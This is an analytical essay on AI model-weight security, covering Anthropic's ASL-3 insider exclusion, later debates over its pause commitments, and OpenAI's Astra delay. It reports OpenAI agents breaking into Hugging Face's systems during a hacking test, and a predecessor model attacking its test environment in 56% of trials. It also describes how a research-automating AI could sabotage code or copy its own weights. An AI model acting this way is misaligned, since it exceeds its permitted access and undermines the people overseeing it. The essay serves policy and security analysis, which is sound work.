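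Publishing details of a company's defences may help an attacker plan without helping the public much. AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026) reports that Anthropic limits what it shares about its security controls for this reason. But this leaves outsiders with less evidence that the controls are adequate.

A developer can reduce the conflict by strengthening protection before it publicises a new ability, and by privately warning governments and the owners of vulnerable systems in the meantime. The AI companies told the American government privately about their cryptographic discoveries. But anyone warned might leak the information, and private warnings cannot reach everyone who needs to prepare. A developer whose defences will take years to finish can hardly keep a dangerous ability secret for that long, so it should plan for attackers who know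 what its model is worth.

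## Anthropic's ASL-3 activation and the exclusion of insiders

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the group of insiders that its ASL-3 Security Standard had to protect against. Eight days later, it applied the standard for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. Critics thought the company had weakened the standard just before having to meet it. Anthropic called the change a minor revision that matched the standard to the threat.

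### From the first policy to the activation

Anthropic had already changed the standard once, in October 2024. Its first policy, in 2023, called for hardened security against non-state attackers and some defence against states. The 2024 version instead gave a list of attackers and promised controls against most insider risk, excluding only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic also published non-binding plans to end permanent high-privilege access to the weights and to give researchers tools that worked without direct access to them.

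Version 2.2 of the policy, which took effect on 14 May 2025, excluded all insiders who were sophisticated, state-compromised, or both.

By then Anthropic had decided to use the ASL-3 standard for its next leading model. Its previous one, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had stayed below the ASL-3 threshold but had improved on some tasks related to biological weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company acted before tests showed a need because it wanted to have the protections ready before a model required them and to start finding and fixing their faults early.

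Anthropic released Opus 4 under ASL-3 on 22 May. The relevant threshold, CBRN-3, preceded CB-1 and also covered radiological and nuclear weapons. Opus 4 did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some of the tests, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 crossed the threshold, and said it might return the model to ASL-2 if further testing showed that it was below the threshold. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model, under ASL-2 the same day.

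Anthropic called its ASL-3 activation a precaution, since its policy allowed it to use a higher standard than it was sure a model needed. That description fits the early preparation. By the release, however, Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, so its policy required the standard, even though nobody knew whether the model was dangerous enough to need it.

### Which attackers the standard covers

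The standard required Anthropic to be "highly protected" against most attempts to steal the weights. It covered attempts by hacktivists, criminal groups, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams, Anthropic's own employees, and state programmes that attack widely without singling out a target. It excluded state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, and about ten non-state groups with state-level resources that can build new kinds of attack around zero-days. Anthropic expected further testing to confirm that a model at this level would not help the excluded attackers do much more harm.

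The exclusion of zero-days is narrower than it looks, because ordinary criminal groups remain in scope and might buy one. RAND found individual zero-days on sale for between $10,000 and $2.5 million.

The footnote on insiders classifies employees by access rather than skill. "Basic" insiders have no access to the systems that process model weights, while "sophisticated" insiders have permanent access or can request temporary access. A researcher who can request access is therefore a sophisticated insider, even if they know nothing about hacking.

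Anthropic's ASL-3 standard differs most from RAND's SL3 in the insiders it excludes. SL3 should stop insiders such as a senior researcher who works with the model every day, but Anthropic's standard has not covered such a researcher since May 2025.

| Attacker | ASL-3 from October 2024 | ASL-3 from 14 May 2025 | RAND's SL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal group | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Employee without access to systems that process the weights | Covered | Covered | Covered |
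| Employee with such access, not working for a state | Covered in most cases | Excluded | Covered |
| Employee working for a state | Excluded if highly sophisticated | Excluded | Left to SL4 and SL5 |
| State hackers who target the company | Excluded | Excluded | Left to SL4 and SL5 |

Anthropic had not promised to meet RAND's SL3. Its policy lists RAND's report as one of several guides to follow where appropriate. But anyone who treats ASL-3 as equivalent to SL3 will overestimate how much protection Anthropic has promised against insiders, who are best placed to steal a model.

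### The main measures

Anthropic added more than 100 security controls for ASL-3. Many are standard at other security-conscious companies. Employees' computers run only approved software, for example, and changes to the most sensitive code need extra review and a cryptographic signature.

Two-person authorisation is the control that bears most directly on insiders. An employee who needs the weights has to log in with a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. These checks make theft harder for the employees whom the standard excludes, but Anthropic does not promise that the checks will stop them.

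Anthropic considers its limits on outgoing data more unusual. Like the cap in the SL5 standard, these limits slow down any copying of the weights. In May 2025 Anthropic called them preliminary and expected them to become low enough over time that a thief would find it very difficult to take the weights before being detected. Work on the limits had already helped, because it forced the company to learn what data normally left its systems.

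The experts RAND consulted argued heatedly about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful and easy to reconcile with normal work, while others thought they would be ineffective and severely disrupt legitimate use. Anthropic's experience so far suggests that a company can use some limits without stopping work. It doesn't fully settle the argument, because the limits strict enough to stop a theft are also the most likely to hinder researchers.

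The number of controls is a poor measure of how well they work together. Anthropic listed reducing "exceptions and bypasses" among its next tasks, but did not disclose how many there were. It had 5.2% of its staff in security and related roles, near the bottom of the 5 to 10% it had expected to need. In 2024 it had reported a similar figure of around 8%, although rapid hiring elsewhere in the company could explain the fall. Outside auditors had suggested important improvements to an early design of the controls. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, had final authority to decide whether the finished controls met the standard.

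### Whether jailbreaks matter more than theft

Anthropic gave its reasons for the wider exclusion in the policy's changelog. One is that the danger behind CBRN-3 comes from many people using a model without safeguards, which is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft. Anyone can copy a jailbreak from a website, but a thief may keep the weights private.

This is probably right about how often jailbreaks and thefts happen, but a theft could do more damage. If a published jailbreak gives 1,000 people unrestricted use of a model for two weeks before Anthropic fixes it, they get 2,000 person-weeks of use. If a thief shares the weights with 20 people for a year, they get about 1,000 person-weeks. If the thief publishes the weights and 1,000 people use them for a year, the total is 52,000. If one theft in ten ends in publication, the average theft provides about 6,100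 person-weeks, about three times as many as the jailbreak.

With five such jailbreaks a year and one theft every twenty years, jailbreaks would account for 10,000 person-weeks a year and theft for about 300. On these invented figures, Anthropic is right to worry mainly about jailbreaks. But if better safeguards cut jailbreaks to one every ten years, they would account for 200 person-weeks a year, and theft would become the larger problem.

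On 22 May Anthropic introduced safeguards intended to do this. They include classifiers that block dangerous biological requests and a process for fixing new jailbreaks within days or weeks. In Anthropic's own tests, experts needed considerable effort to find universal jailbreaks. The better these product safeguards work, the weaker the argument that weight theft hardly matters.

A stolen model is also more useful than a jailbroken one for a long weapons project, because Anthropic can't cut off the user. Anthropic warns in its activation report that stolen weights would provide the "persistent and unfettered access" central to its threat model. A stolen copy therefore helps each user more than a jailbreak does, though a jailbreak may reach more people.

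The day after the activation, the AI safety researcher Greenblatt (2025) added in *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes* that someone with no interest in weapons might steal the weights for their commercial value. The copies might then spread widely, and better ways of using the model could make them more dangerous later. Greenblatt still had some sympathy for Anthropic's view that weight security is not very important at this biological threshold. He objected much more strongly to applying the same standard to models that can do AI research.

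### How many people could take the weights

Anthropic also argued that the relatively few employees capable of stealing a model do not significantly affect the level of risk. This makes sense if the concern is how many people can make a weapon. A few dozen employees add very little to the thousands of people who might use a jailbreak, and most of these employees already have legitimate access to the model at work.

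The argument is weaker if an employee passes the weights on, because one thief can then give many others access. The risk therefore depends on the chance that at least one employee does this, which in turn depends on how many employees have access. Greenblatt pointed out that outsiders did not know that number. If "systems that process model weights" covers most of the ways staff work with a model, the exclusion could apply to a large share of technical employees.

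The risk of theft can depend heavily on how many people count as sophisticated insiders. In November 2025, Habryka reported in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that people he had asked assumed there were 50 to 100. He estimated 2,000 to 3,000 if the term included staff at the cloud companies that host Claude. If each insider had a one in 10,000 chance per year of stealing the weights, 75 insiders would commit an average of 0.0075 thefts a year, and 2,500 would commit 0.25.

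In the earlier worked example, moving to a higher security level cut thefts from 0.2 a year to 0.025. Leaving 75 insiders outside the defences would raise that figure only to about 0.033, but leaving 2,500 outside would raise it to 0.275, which is worse than at the lower security level. Anthropic's argument therefore depends heavily on how few people have access, and its plan to remove permanent access could do more for security than the wording of the footnote.

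Greenblatt also doubted that a company could be highly protected against organised criminals if its standard excluded these insiders, because criminals often hack an employee and use that person's access. Several of RAND's examples fit this pattern. In the breach of the password manager LastPass, attackers exploited software on an employee's personal computer, recorded the employee's password and used it to reach sensitive material. RAND also cites a phishing service, sold for $400 a month, that could get past ordinary multifactor authentication.

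Anthropic's standard covers criminals who hijack employees' accounts, because they are outsiders. Its physical security keys should help, since a stolen password is not enough to log in. A willing employee is harder to stop because they have the key, can give a plausible reason for needing the weights, and know which colleague is likely to approve the request. So a company could stop most of these criminals and still be unable to stop its own researchers.

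Coercion is harder to classify. Anthropic considered that someone might force an employee to help with an attack. If a criminal gang threatens a researcher who has access to the weights, the gang is in scope but the researcher is an excluded insider. The policy does not explain whether such an attack is in scope.

RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to model weights. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless a company aggressively reduces that number, for instance to the low tens. Others considered this unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND proposes a compromise in which researchers work through restricted tools that do not let them copy the weights, much as Anthropic planned in October 2024. If those tools work, a company can let many researchers use the weights while few people are able to steal them.

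### The model acting inside the company

The policy's lower threshold for automated research, AI R&D-4, also called for the ASL-3 Security Standard. Anthropic argued that the danger at this threshold came from AI systems carrying out sabotage inside the company and generally did not depend on theft of model weights.

That danger is real, but theft could still do harm. Greenblatt guessed that a model at this threshold would make AI research about 1.5 times as fast. If so, a well-equipped rival that stole it would gain about six extra months of progress in the first year. Anthropic's argument is also hard to reconcile with its own policy, because if theft adds so little to the danger, it is unclear why the threshold required a standard for protecting weights.

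The risk of internal sabotage by AI systems may even be a reason to defend against sophisticated insiders. An AI system that does a researcher's job needs much of a researcher's access. If it pursued goals of its own, it could try to alter code or copy its weights to another computer. Many of the controls that would stop a disloyal researcher would also hinder the AI, so a company that does not aim to stop such a researcher has less reason to be confident that it could stop the AI.

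None of this affected Opus 4 directly, since Anthropic activated ASL-3 because of the biological threshold, but it did affect later models. Greenblatt stressed that ASL-3 had to suffice for every model until one reached an ASL-4 threshold, and the ASL-4 threshold for AI research was very high. Anthropic estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, from a 4.2-fold increase in computing power, a 2.8-fold gain from better algorithms and a threefold gain from improvements after training. To cross the ASL-4 threshold for AI research, a model had to produce two years of such growth in a single year, roughly a thousandfold increase.

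Greenblatt thought this might not happen until AI was speeding up research about fivefold. Until then, Anthropic could keep a model under a standard that did not cover researchers with access, even though the model might be enormously valuable to a rival. He suggested that AI R&D-4 should require ASL-4 security. This is the strongest objection to the wider exclusion, because the reasons for excluding insiders in the case of biological weapons do little to justify it for automated research.

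### Changing the rule just before it applied

Greenblatt's complaint about timing applies whether or not the exclusion was sensible. He wrote that "quietly lowering the bar at the last minute" is not how safety policies should work. He also suspected that Anthropic's controls met the new standard but not the old one, since the company would otherwise have had little reason to change the rule. If so, Anthropic might have been violating its policy before 14 May.

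He offered some innocent explanations himself. Anthropic might have had temporary measures that met the old standard but were too costly to keep. It might have found a weakness in a late security assessment and covered it with temporary measures until the rule changed. Or it might have decided only after 14 May that Opus 4 needed ASL-3, although this would have left barely a week before release.

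Alternatively, nobody may have looked closely at the footnote until the company had to check its controls against it. Staff might then have noticed that it committed the company to more than they thought the threat required. The change would then have come late even without a failed assessment, so the timing alone is weak evidence of a breach. To tell these cases apart, outsiders would need to know when Anthropic finished and assessed its controls, when it made its decision about Opus 4, and how many employees the new wording excluded.

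Anthropic disclosed the change in a marked-up copy of the policy and explained its reasons in the changelog, and Greenblatt gave it credit for this. When a journalist asked that month about changes to the policy's commitments, a company spokesperson denied that Anthropic could rewrite them at any time and pointed to its formal procedure. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body set up to help hold the company to its mission. This procedure prevents one executive from changing a rule alone. It is less reassuring when the company's leaders agree on a change that makes an imminent release easier, because the trust has no veto.

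The change also makes it harder for employees to hold Anthropic to its standard. Greenblatt noted that one of the easiest ways for security-minded employees to judge the defences is to consider how they would steal the weights themselves. Before 14 May, a researcher who found an easy way to steal the weights had good evidence that the company was falling short, but after that date the company could reply that the standard did not cover theft by that researcher.

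Greenblatt did not think somewhat weaker security for Opus 4 was a great danger in itself, and he considered most other companies' policies worse. He worried more that the public would have just as little information when the stakes were higher. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic's own account of its 2026 rewrite, says the earlier policy pushed the company to develop stronger safeguards, and gives the ASL-3 rules for its products as an example. The footnote is a less encouraging example, because Anthropic closed any gap between its rule and its practice at least partly by changing the rule.

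### The promise to define ASL-4

Critics raised a second objection in the week of the release. In 2023 Anthropic had promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, including capability thresholds and "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show when a model was getting close to those thresholds. In May 2025 it released an ASL-3 model without having published such tests or the full ASL-4 safeguards.

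Anthropic's spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to the October 2024 revision, which changed the levels from describing both models and protections to describing only protections. In March 2025 Anthropic also said it would not keep its commitment to define the next level's tests in advance. It argued that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat groups, and promised instead to review all its thresholds whenever it moved to stronger safeguards.

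An Anthropic employee replied online that the ASL-4 thresholds were clearly specified and that the company had tested Opus 4 against them. The first claim was largely true. CBRN-4, for example, covered models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. The employee also named AI R&D-4, but the policy matched that threshold with ASL-3 security. However, a threshold only determines when stronger protection is necessary. In the policy, Anthropic said little about the protection itself beyond the aim of stopping theft by states, and promised more details later.

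The two disputes are connected. When Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the threats ASL-3 covers, it had no detailed standard for the next level that would cover them. It promised to keep improving its protections against such insiders as it prepared for higher levels, and on the day of the activation it repeated that it would work on "more sophisticated insider threats". Neither promise included a date or a level of protection that an outsider could check.

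### Whether cloud providers' staff are insiders

Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, later asked whether the exclusion extended beyond Anthropic's own staff. Amazon, Google and Microsoft host Claude in their data centres, so copies of the weights are on machines that Anthropic does not own. The standard requires protection against corporate espionage teams. Habryka argued that such a team at one of these companies, with a senior executive's support, would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines and could extract the weights without much difficulty. He concluded that Anthropic was probably breaking its policy.

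He did not consider the arrangement especially reckless, and he put the chance at about 6% that any of the three companies would think such a theft worth attempting in the next year. He argued that Anthropic had promised protection against a kind of attacker and had not exempted its own suppliers.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that ASL-3 protections applied in every cloud environment. Holden Karnofsky, by then at Anthropic, said that the 14 May change had put this threat out of scope, because he understood "insider" to include people at other companies who had authorised access. Both answers could be true, since a company can protect itself against attackers it does not promise to stop, but they give outsiders very different assurances.

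Habryka replied that everyone he had asked outside Anthropic took "insiders" to mean Anthropic's staff. RAND's usage did not settle the question. One commenter noted that RAND gives company employees as an example of insider threats, which suggests that others count too. Another found that RAND hardly ever mentions anyone else in this context.

Karnofsky later acknowledged that he had been thinking of people authorised to access the weights themselves. The footnote refers to the larger group with access to the systems that process the weights, and he could not find out why Anthropic had worded it that way. He then said that he regarded cloud employees with physical access but no authorisation as covered by the standard, and that he had the impression Anthropic was highly protected against them. Habryka thought such protection unlikely. On Karnofsky's reading, Habryka's original complaint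 still stood, because these employees were again among the attackers Anthropic had promised to stop.

They also disagreed about what physical access makes possible. Another commenter pointed to Amazon's Nitro system, which is designed to keep even the most privileged Amazon employees from accessing customers' data. An outside security firm had found no gaps in it. Habryka answered that attackers with free access to the hardware have a long record of success, and that Anthropic's own paper on protecting models in use recommends measures that are not yet standard in data centres. The SL5 Task Force later found that commercial security models for AI chips exclude physical attacks, which gives his side some support, although such a theft would also have to go unnoticed by many colleagues.

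Karnofsky said that, for models at this level, he worried mainly about individuals and small groups of terrorists, and thought it was enough to stop most opportunistic attackers. Anthropic had already promised almost exactly that under ASL-2. If he is right, Opus 4 hardly needed the stronger security standard for its biological abilities, and excluding insiders did little harm in its case. In that case, ASL-3's written scope was also a poor guide to the protection that Anthropic's staff thought necessary.

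Karnofsky concluded that the policy probably should not have been so specific, because a company cannot know in advance which measures will matter most. Habryka thought clearer definitions would have been enough. A less specific policy would be easier to adapt, and Anthropic would be less likely to break it by accident, but it would be harder for outsiders to check. Greenblatt and Habryka had both relied on the footnote's wording to identify which thieves Anthropic no longer promised to stop.

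## What a developer should do when capability arrives before protection

Suppose a developer's policy requires SL4 before it holds a certain kind of model, and the developer is still two years from SL4 when it becomes able to train one. It can comply by not training the model or, if the model already exists, by deleting the weights or locking them away offline. But it can't use the model before reaching SL4 and still comply. So a developer that calls a security requirement impossible usually means that it would lose too much by going without the model.

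A policy can require the developer to go without a new capability until it can protect the model's weights. It can also accept the best protection available at the time, or stop applying when competitors ignore the same danger. In 2023, Anthropic promised to go without the capability until the protection was ready. Since February 2026, it has promised only the protection it expects to achieve regardless of what its competitors do.

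### What each choice does to the risk of theft

If a developer pauses before training a model, there are no weights to steal. Pausing partway through training leaves partly trained weights, which are worth less than finished ones and can be moved to offline storage. Delaying only the release leaves the finished weights on the developer's machines, where a thief can still reach them. It is therefore hard to judge the risk of theft from an announced "pause" unless the developer specifies which work has stopped.

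A developer that keeps a finished model internal does not have to copy the weights to servers that customers can reach, but its staff still need working copies. Axios reports that Anthropic uses Model 2 and Mythos 5 heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. Anthropic described Model 2 as an exploratory version that it had never intended to release, so it did not withhold the model as dangerous, but the weights are exposed in the same way as those of a model that was. They may attract more attackers than a released model's weights, since outsiders cannot buy access to Model 2 or distil it.

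Limiting a release to approved customers, as with Mythos, can reduce the harm from a theft by giving defenders time to fix their software, but it does not make the weights harder to steal.

Governments can supply protection that a company cannot buy. An intelligence agency may know who is planning an attack, and a state can vet staff more thoroughly than an employer can. Under Nevo's plan, a developer could also move its weights to a secure government site. This help will come slowly unless someone has prepared for it in advance, and every official with access to the weights is another possible insider threat. A government can also regulate competitors so that a careful developer does not lose its lead by holding back.

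If the developer proceeds and discloses the gap, the disclosure does not make the weights any safer, and it may attract thieves as well as warn the public. Disclosure is worth adding to any of the other choices but is a poor substitute for them.

A developer whose model turns out to be more capable than expected can take the finished weights offline within days and then decide what else to do. Deciding how long to keep them offline while competitors continue working is harder.

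### The promise to pause and its exceptions

In May 2025, Anthropic still described its 2023 policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risks acceptable. Many people took this to mean the company would pause if its security fell behind.

The promise always had an exception, which GovAI traces to a narrow clause in the first version. That clause let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The October 2024 version made the exception much broader, allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if any other developer, even a merely careless one, passed or was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then put significant effort into persuading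 the American government to regulate the danger.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the language about pausing. It separates Anthropic's own plans, such as maintaining its ASL-3 protections, from Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry, which include security roughly in line with SL4.

Anthropic did not lower any protection already in place, but GovAI points out that the policy's default changed. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with a high standard and could lower it if competitors did less. It now begins with a lower standard and will raise it if competitors do more or if Anthropic has a clear lead. As a result, the policy no longer calls for strong protection when nobody knows what competitors are doing.

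### Anthropic's reasons

The main reason is a collective action problem. The total risk from AI depends on every leading developer, so each company's sensible choice depends on what the others do. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused to improve its safeguards while the rest carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

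Anthropic also cited RAND's judgement, in its announcement of the new policy, that SL5 was not currently possible and would probably require help from the national security community. This is a good reason not to promise SL5, but a weaker reason to stop promising SL4, which Anthropic recommends for its two most demanding thresholds. The impossibility of SL5 also does not show that a developer should go ahead without it, since the developer could wait. Anthropic needs the argument about competitors to support going ahead.

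GovAI reports another reason, which is that the old policy gave Anthropic's staff an incentive to find that a model fell just short of a high threshold. Declaring that the model had crossed it could have forced the company into very costly security work or a pause. Staff may assess models more honestly if the consequences of declaring that a model has crossed a threshold are milder. The incentive is more of a problem now than it would be with clear tests, because developers have to rely heavily on judgement to decide whether a model has crossed.

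### When a lone pause helps

We can test the argument about competitors, counting only thefts, by extending the earlier worked example. A developer's current security allows 0.2 thefts a year on average. Better security, ready in twelve months, will reduce that to 0.025. A competitor is six months behind, and a single attacker always targets the most capable model that exists. The table gives the average number of thefts over two years from the day the developer could have its new model.

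| What the companies do | First year | Second year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer continues and finishes its security on time | 0.2 | 0.025 | 0.225 |
| The developer continues and never finishes its security | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| The developer pauses for three months | 0.15 | 0.025 | 0.175 |
| The developer pauses alone for a year, and the competitor's security allows 0.2 thefts a year | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
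| The developer pauses alone for a year, and the competitor's security allows 0.4 thefts a year | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Both companies pause for a year and adopt the better security | 0 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

These invented figures support Anthropic's view of a long pause. In this example, a developer that stops for a year loses its lead after six months, and the most valuable weights then belong to a company that has not improved its security. A joint pause is far better than anything the developer can do alone.

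But the result depends on the developer finishing its security while it continues developing models. If it never finishes, pausing unilaterally for a year is better than continuing, as long as the competitor's weights are no easier to steal. A close race makes the developer less likely to finish, because it will want its engineers working on the next model.

The three-month pause is the best choice the developer can make alone, because it ends before the competitor catches up. A developer should therefore be willing to use part of its lead on security. Three months may be enough to finish switching on defences that are already largely built. It won't help a company that hasn't yet ordered the chips or chosen the building, so a pause is useful only if the developer has prepared early.

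The example leaves out a lot. An attacker might settle for the second-best model if it is easier to steal, and continuing would then do less to protect anyone. A pause might also persuade competitors or governments to act, which would make a lone pause more like the joint pause.

### Commitments that depend on competitors

Anthropic kept some promises to delay, but made them conditional on the competition. They apply to what it calls "highly capable" models, meaning those past its threshold for automated AI research. Version 3.4 of the policy, from July 2026, covers three situations:

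- **Anthropic is in the lead.** If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, Anthropic will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and release as needed until it has one, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead.
- **Competitors have strong safety measures.** If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their reduction of risk. It will delay until it can.
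- **A competitor has a better safeguard.** If Anthropic could adopt the safeguard at a similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay. This promise is not limited to highly capable models.

The promise for a company in the lead is much like the short pause in the table, because it ends when the company loses its lead. Neither promise to delay covers the most likely situation, in which one careless competitor is close behind. They also don't cover a model that crosses CB-2, the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons, unless the model can also automate AI research.

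The evidence may also be hard to get. Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Weight security is especially hard to judge because developers keep the details from attackers, and so from each other. A company could satisfy the condition about competitors' safety measures without Anthropic ever having strong evidence of it.

In April 2026 Anthropic added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other situations, but this doesn't oblige the company to pause.

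When Anthropic relies heavily on marginal risk, arguing that competitors' models make its own contribution relatively small, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve the risk report. This gives the trust more power than it has over changes to the policy itself. Anthropic must also explain how its competitors affected the decision and what it has done to encourage regulation.

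### The goals for security research

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap is meant to maintain the pressure that the promise to pause once created. It sets public goals with dates. Anthropic grades its own progress on these goals but does not treat them as binding. The most ambitious goals for weight security were the "moonshot" projects on protecting against the world's best-resourced attackers.

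In February 2026 Anthropic promised to start one to three such projects by April. *Previous goals*, Anthropic's archive of the roadmap, lists the candidates, which included continuous vetting of staff in high-risk jobs and a system in which even researchers would never handle the weights directly. Anthropic chose two others. One was a small prototype of its research systems under extreme security, with isolated networks and physical controls. The other was a way to prove that an output came from a particular set of weights, which would help the company detect tampering with a model but would not stop anyone from copying it.

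On 5 May Anthropic moved the deadline for the first phase of the prototype from 15 May to 30 September so that staff could work on more ordinary security improvements. This is defensible because a company with basic weaknesses gains little from exotic defences. In the same update, Anthropic wrote that after early discussions it was sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, "when powerful AI may be developed". If Anthropic's doubts are right, a developer can't count on early isolation, which would otherwise be the quickest useful part of SL5.

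By October the company considered both projects largely achieved. It had built prototype environments and run real work in them to measure how much they reduced productivity. It had also listed the controls it would need and begun to introduce them, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. But it had done little on the matching physical controls, which include some of the protections against states that take longest to put in place.

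Anthropic's broader security goal is to make a strong majority of the improvements on an internal list by 1 July 2027. Since October, that list has included the physical security of its data centres. But the roadmap also treats it as plausible that Anthropic's models could automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. Anthropic expects to have met most of its goals by then, but it could meet the main goal for weight security up to six months later. Under the lower security level in the worked example, a six-month gap carries roughly a one-in-ten chance of theft.

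### Whether a rule that gives way still requires anything

A rule that applies only when competitors follow it too has no effect if they never do. Mowshowitz makes a version of this objection in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He reads the new policy as making almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models, because Anthropic promises to make a good argument and then decides for itself whether the argument is good.

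GovAI's researchers shared some of this concern. They thought dropping the promise made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Under the old promise, Anthropic would have faced public scrutiny and perhaps regulation if it broke its word. A pause could have done even more good, because it would have been a credible signal of danger and might have moved others to act. Publishing a report that the risk is unacceptable, with reasons for going ahead anyway, will hardly have the same effect. Other companies with similar policies may now weaken them without adding anything in return.

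GovAI's researchers reply that the old promise was worth less than it seemed. They think Anthropic had three options. It could have kept the promise and paused, but it believed it would then have lost its place at the frontier. It could have kept the promise and used the exception, which would have tempted it to understate how much risk it was adding. Or it could drop the promise, explain why, and publish more about its risks and plans. GovAI prefers the last option because it considers an honest account of what a company will do better than a commitment the company won't follow. Its researchers had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause.

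Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, objects in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* to treating every revision as suspect. He wants it to be hard to change good policies for bad reasons, but not to make every policy change hard. This is reasonable for rules that turn out to be mistaken. A promise to pause is different because it is meant to hold when it becomes hard to keep, and competition is exactly the difficulty that people foresaw in 2023.

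The objection is therefore right about SL4, which Anthropic no longer has to reach unless one of the conditions about competitors is met. But the policy still requires Anthropic to maintain ASL-3, publish its reasons, and get approval for arguments based on marginal risk, whatever its competitors do.

GovAI suggests that Anthropic could have made more promises of this kind, such as a minimum level of staffing or investment for its roadmap goals. Such promises seem the most useful remedy for inadequate weight security. A company can fund the slow preparatory work without stopping its research, so it has little excuse to cite competitors as a reason not to. Outsiders could also check a budget more easily than they could judge the quality of an argument.

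GovAI also argues that, by Anthropic's own logic, the company should push harder for regulation, because only rules that apply to everyone solve a collective action problem. In October, Anthropic set itself a deadline of 15 January 2027 to publish options for governments to address the pace of AI development, or to explain why it had decided not to.

### What OpenAI's framework demanded

OpenAI faced the same problem in August 2026 under a policy that still included a halt. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires a halt at the Critical level only until the company has specified adequate protections, which it can do long before it builds them. But the framework also requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model.

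Under the framework's exception for competitors, OpenAI may lower its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must publicly acknowledge the change and stay more protective than the other developer. These conditions are stricter than those in Anthropic's 2024 exception, which applied even if the competitor was only about to cross a threshold. OpenAI did not cite the exception when it announced the Astra delay.

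In 2025 OpenAI had not yet written a Critical standard and expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level, but Astra arrived before it did so. On 7 August 2026 the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability.

### The delay and what ended it

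OpenAI paused the internal activities on Astra that did not yet meet its new security rules and let the others continue. The rules included encryption and stronger protection for the weights, isolated testing and restricted network access. OpenAI also told the White House about the delay, which an official described to Axios as voluntary (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

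OpenAI had already paused some training after a separate incident. During a test of hacking skills that summer, its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI did not know about the breach until a week later. This delay suggests that OpenAI may also be slow to notice if someone steals its model weights. After the incident, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The pause covered some of Astra's training, although Astra had no part in the breach.

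The largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), OpenAI reported that the new security work had caused great cost and delays to its research. Monitoring alone increased the computing power needed to run the monitored models by roughly 20%. Many Astra workloads had yet to be moved to more secure systems.

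OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September, it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached the Critical level and that its safeguards were good enough for release. It released the model two days later, less than four weeks after announcing the delay, and limited the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers. The delay ended because OpenAI judged its own safeguards sufficient. Under the framework, an internal group of senior staff advises on whether safeguards are sufficient and the company's leaders decide, with oversight from a board committee.

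Most of the published evidence for this judgement concerned misuse of the model and misbehaviour by it, not how hard its weights are to steal. For example, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulated version of the Hugging Face test, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems 56% of the time and Astra never did.

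Holding back the large run meant that a more valuable set of weights could not be stolen for a few weeks, because it did not yet exist. Astra's own weights did exist, so OpenAI had to protect them in the meantime. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes encryption and tighter access controls for saved copies of the model. These measures are useful, and OpenAI might not have introduced them so quickly without the framework. But nobody can build shielded rooms or design new chips in four weeks, so the delay cannot have provided the protections against states that take longer to build.

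Astra is a small test of the argument about competitors, because OpenAI slowed down while Anthropic carried on. One AI analyst told Axios in August that Anthropic would most likely reach human-level AI first if everyone else held back, but OpenAI still accepted the delay. By late September it was also holding back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) places this delay amid a broader push within the industry to let safety measures catch up. A leading developer will evidently accept a delay of weeks without a guarantee that others will match it. No developer has yet tried a delay of a year or more, which state-level protection could require.

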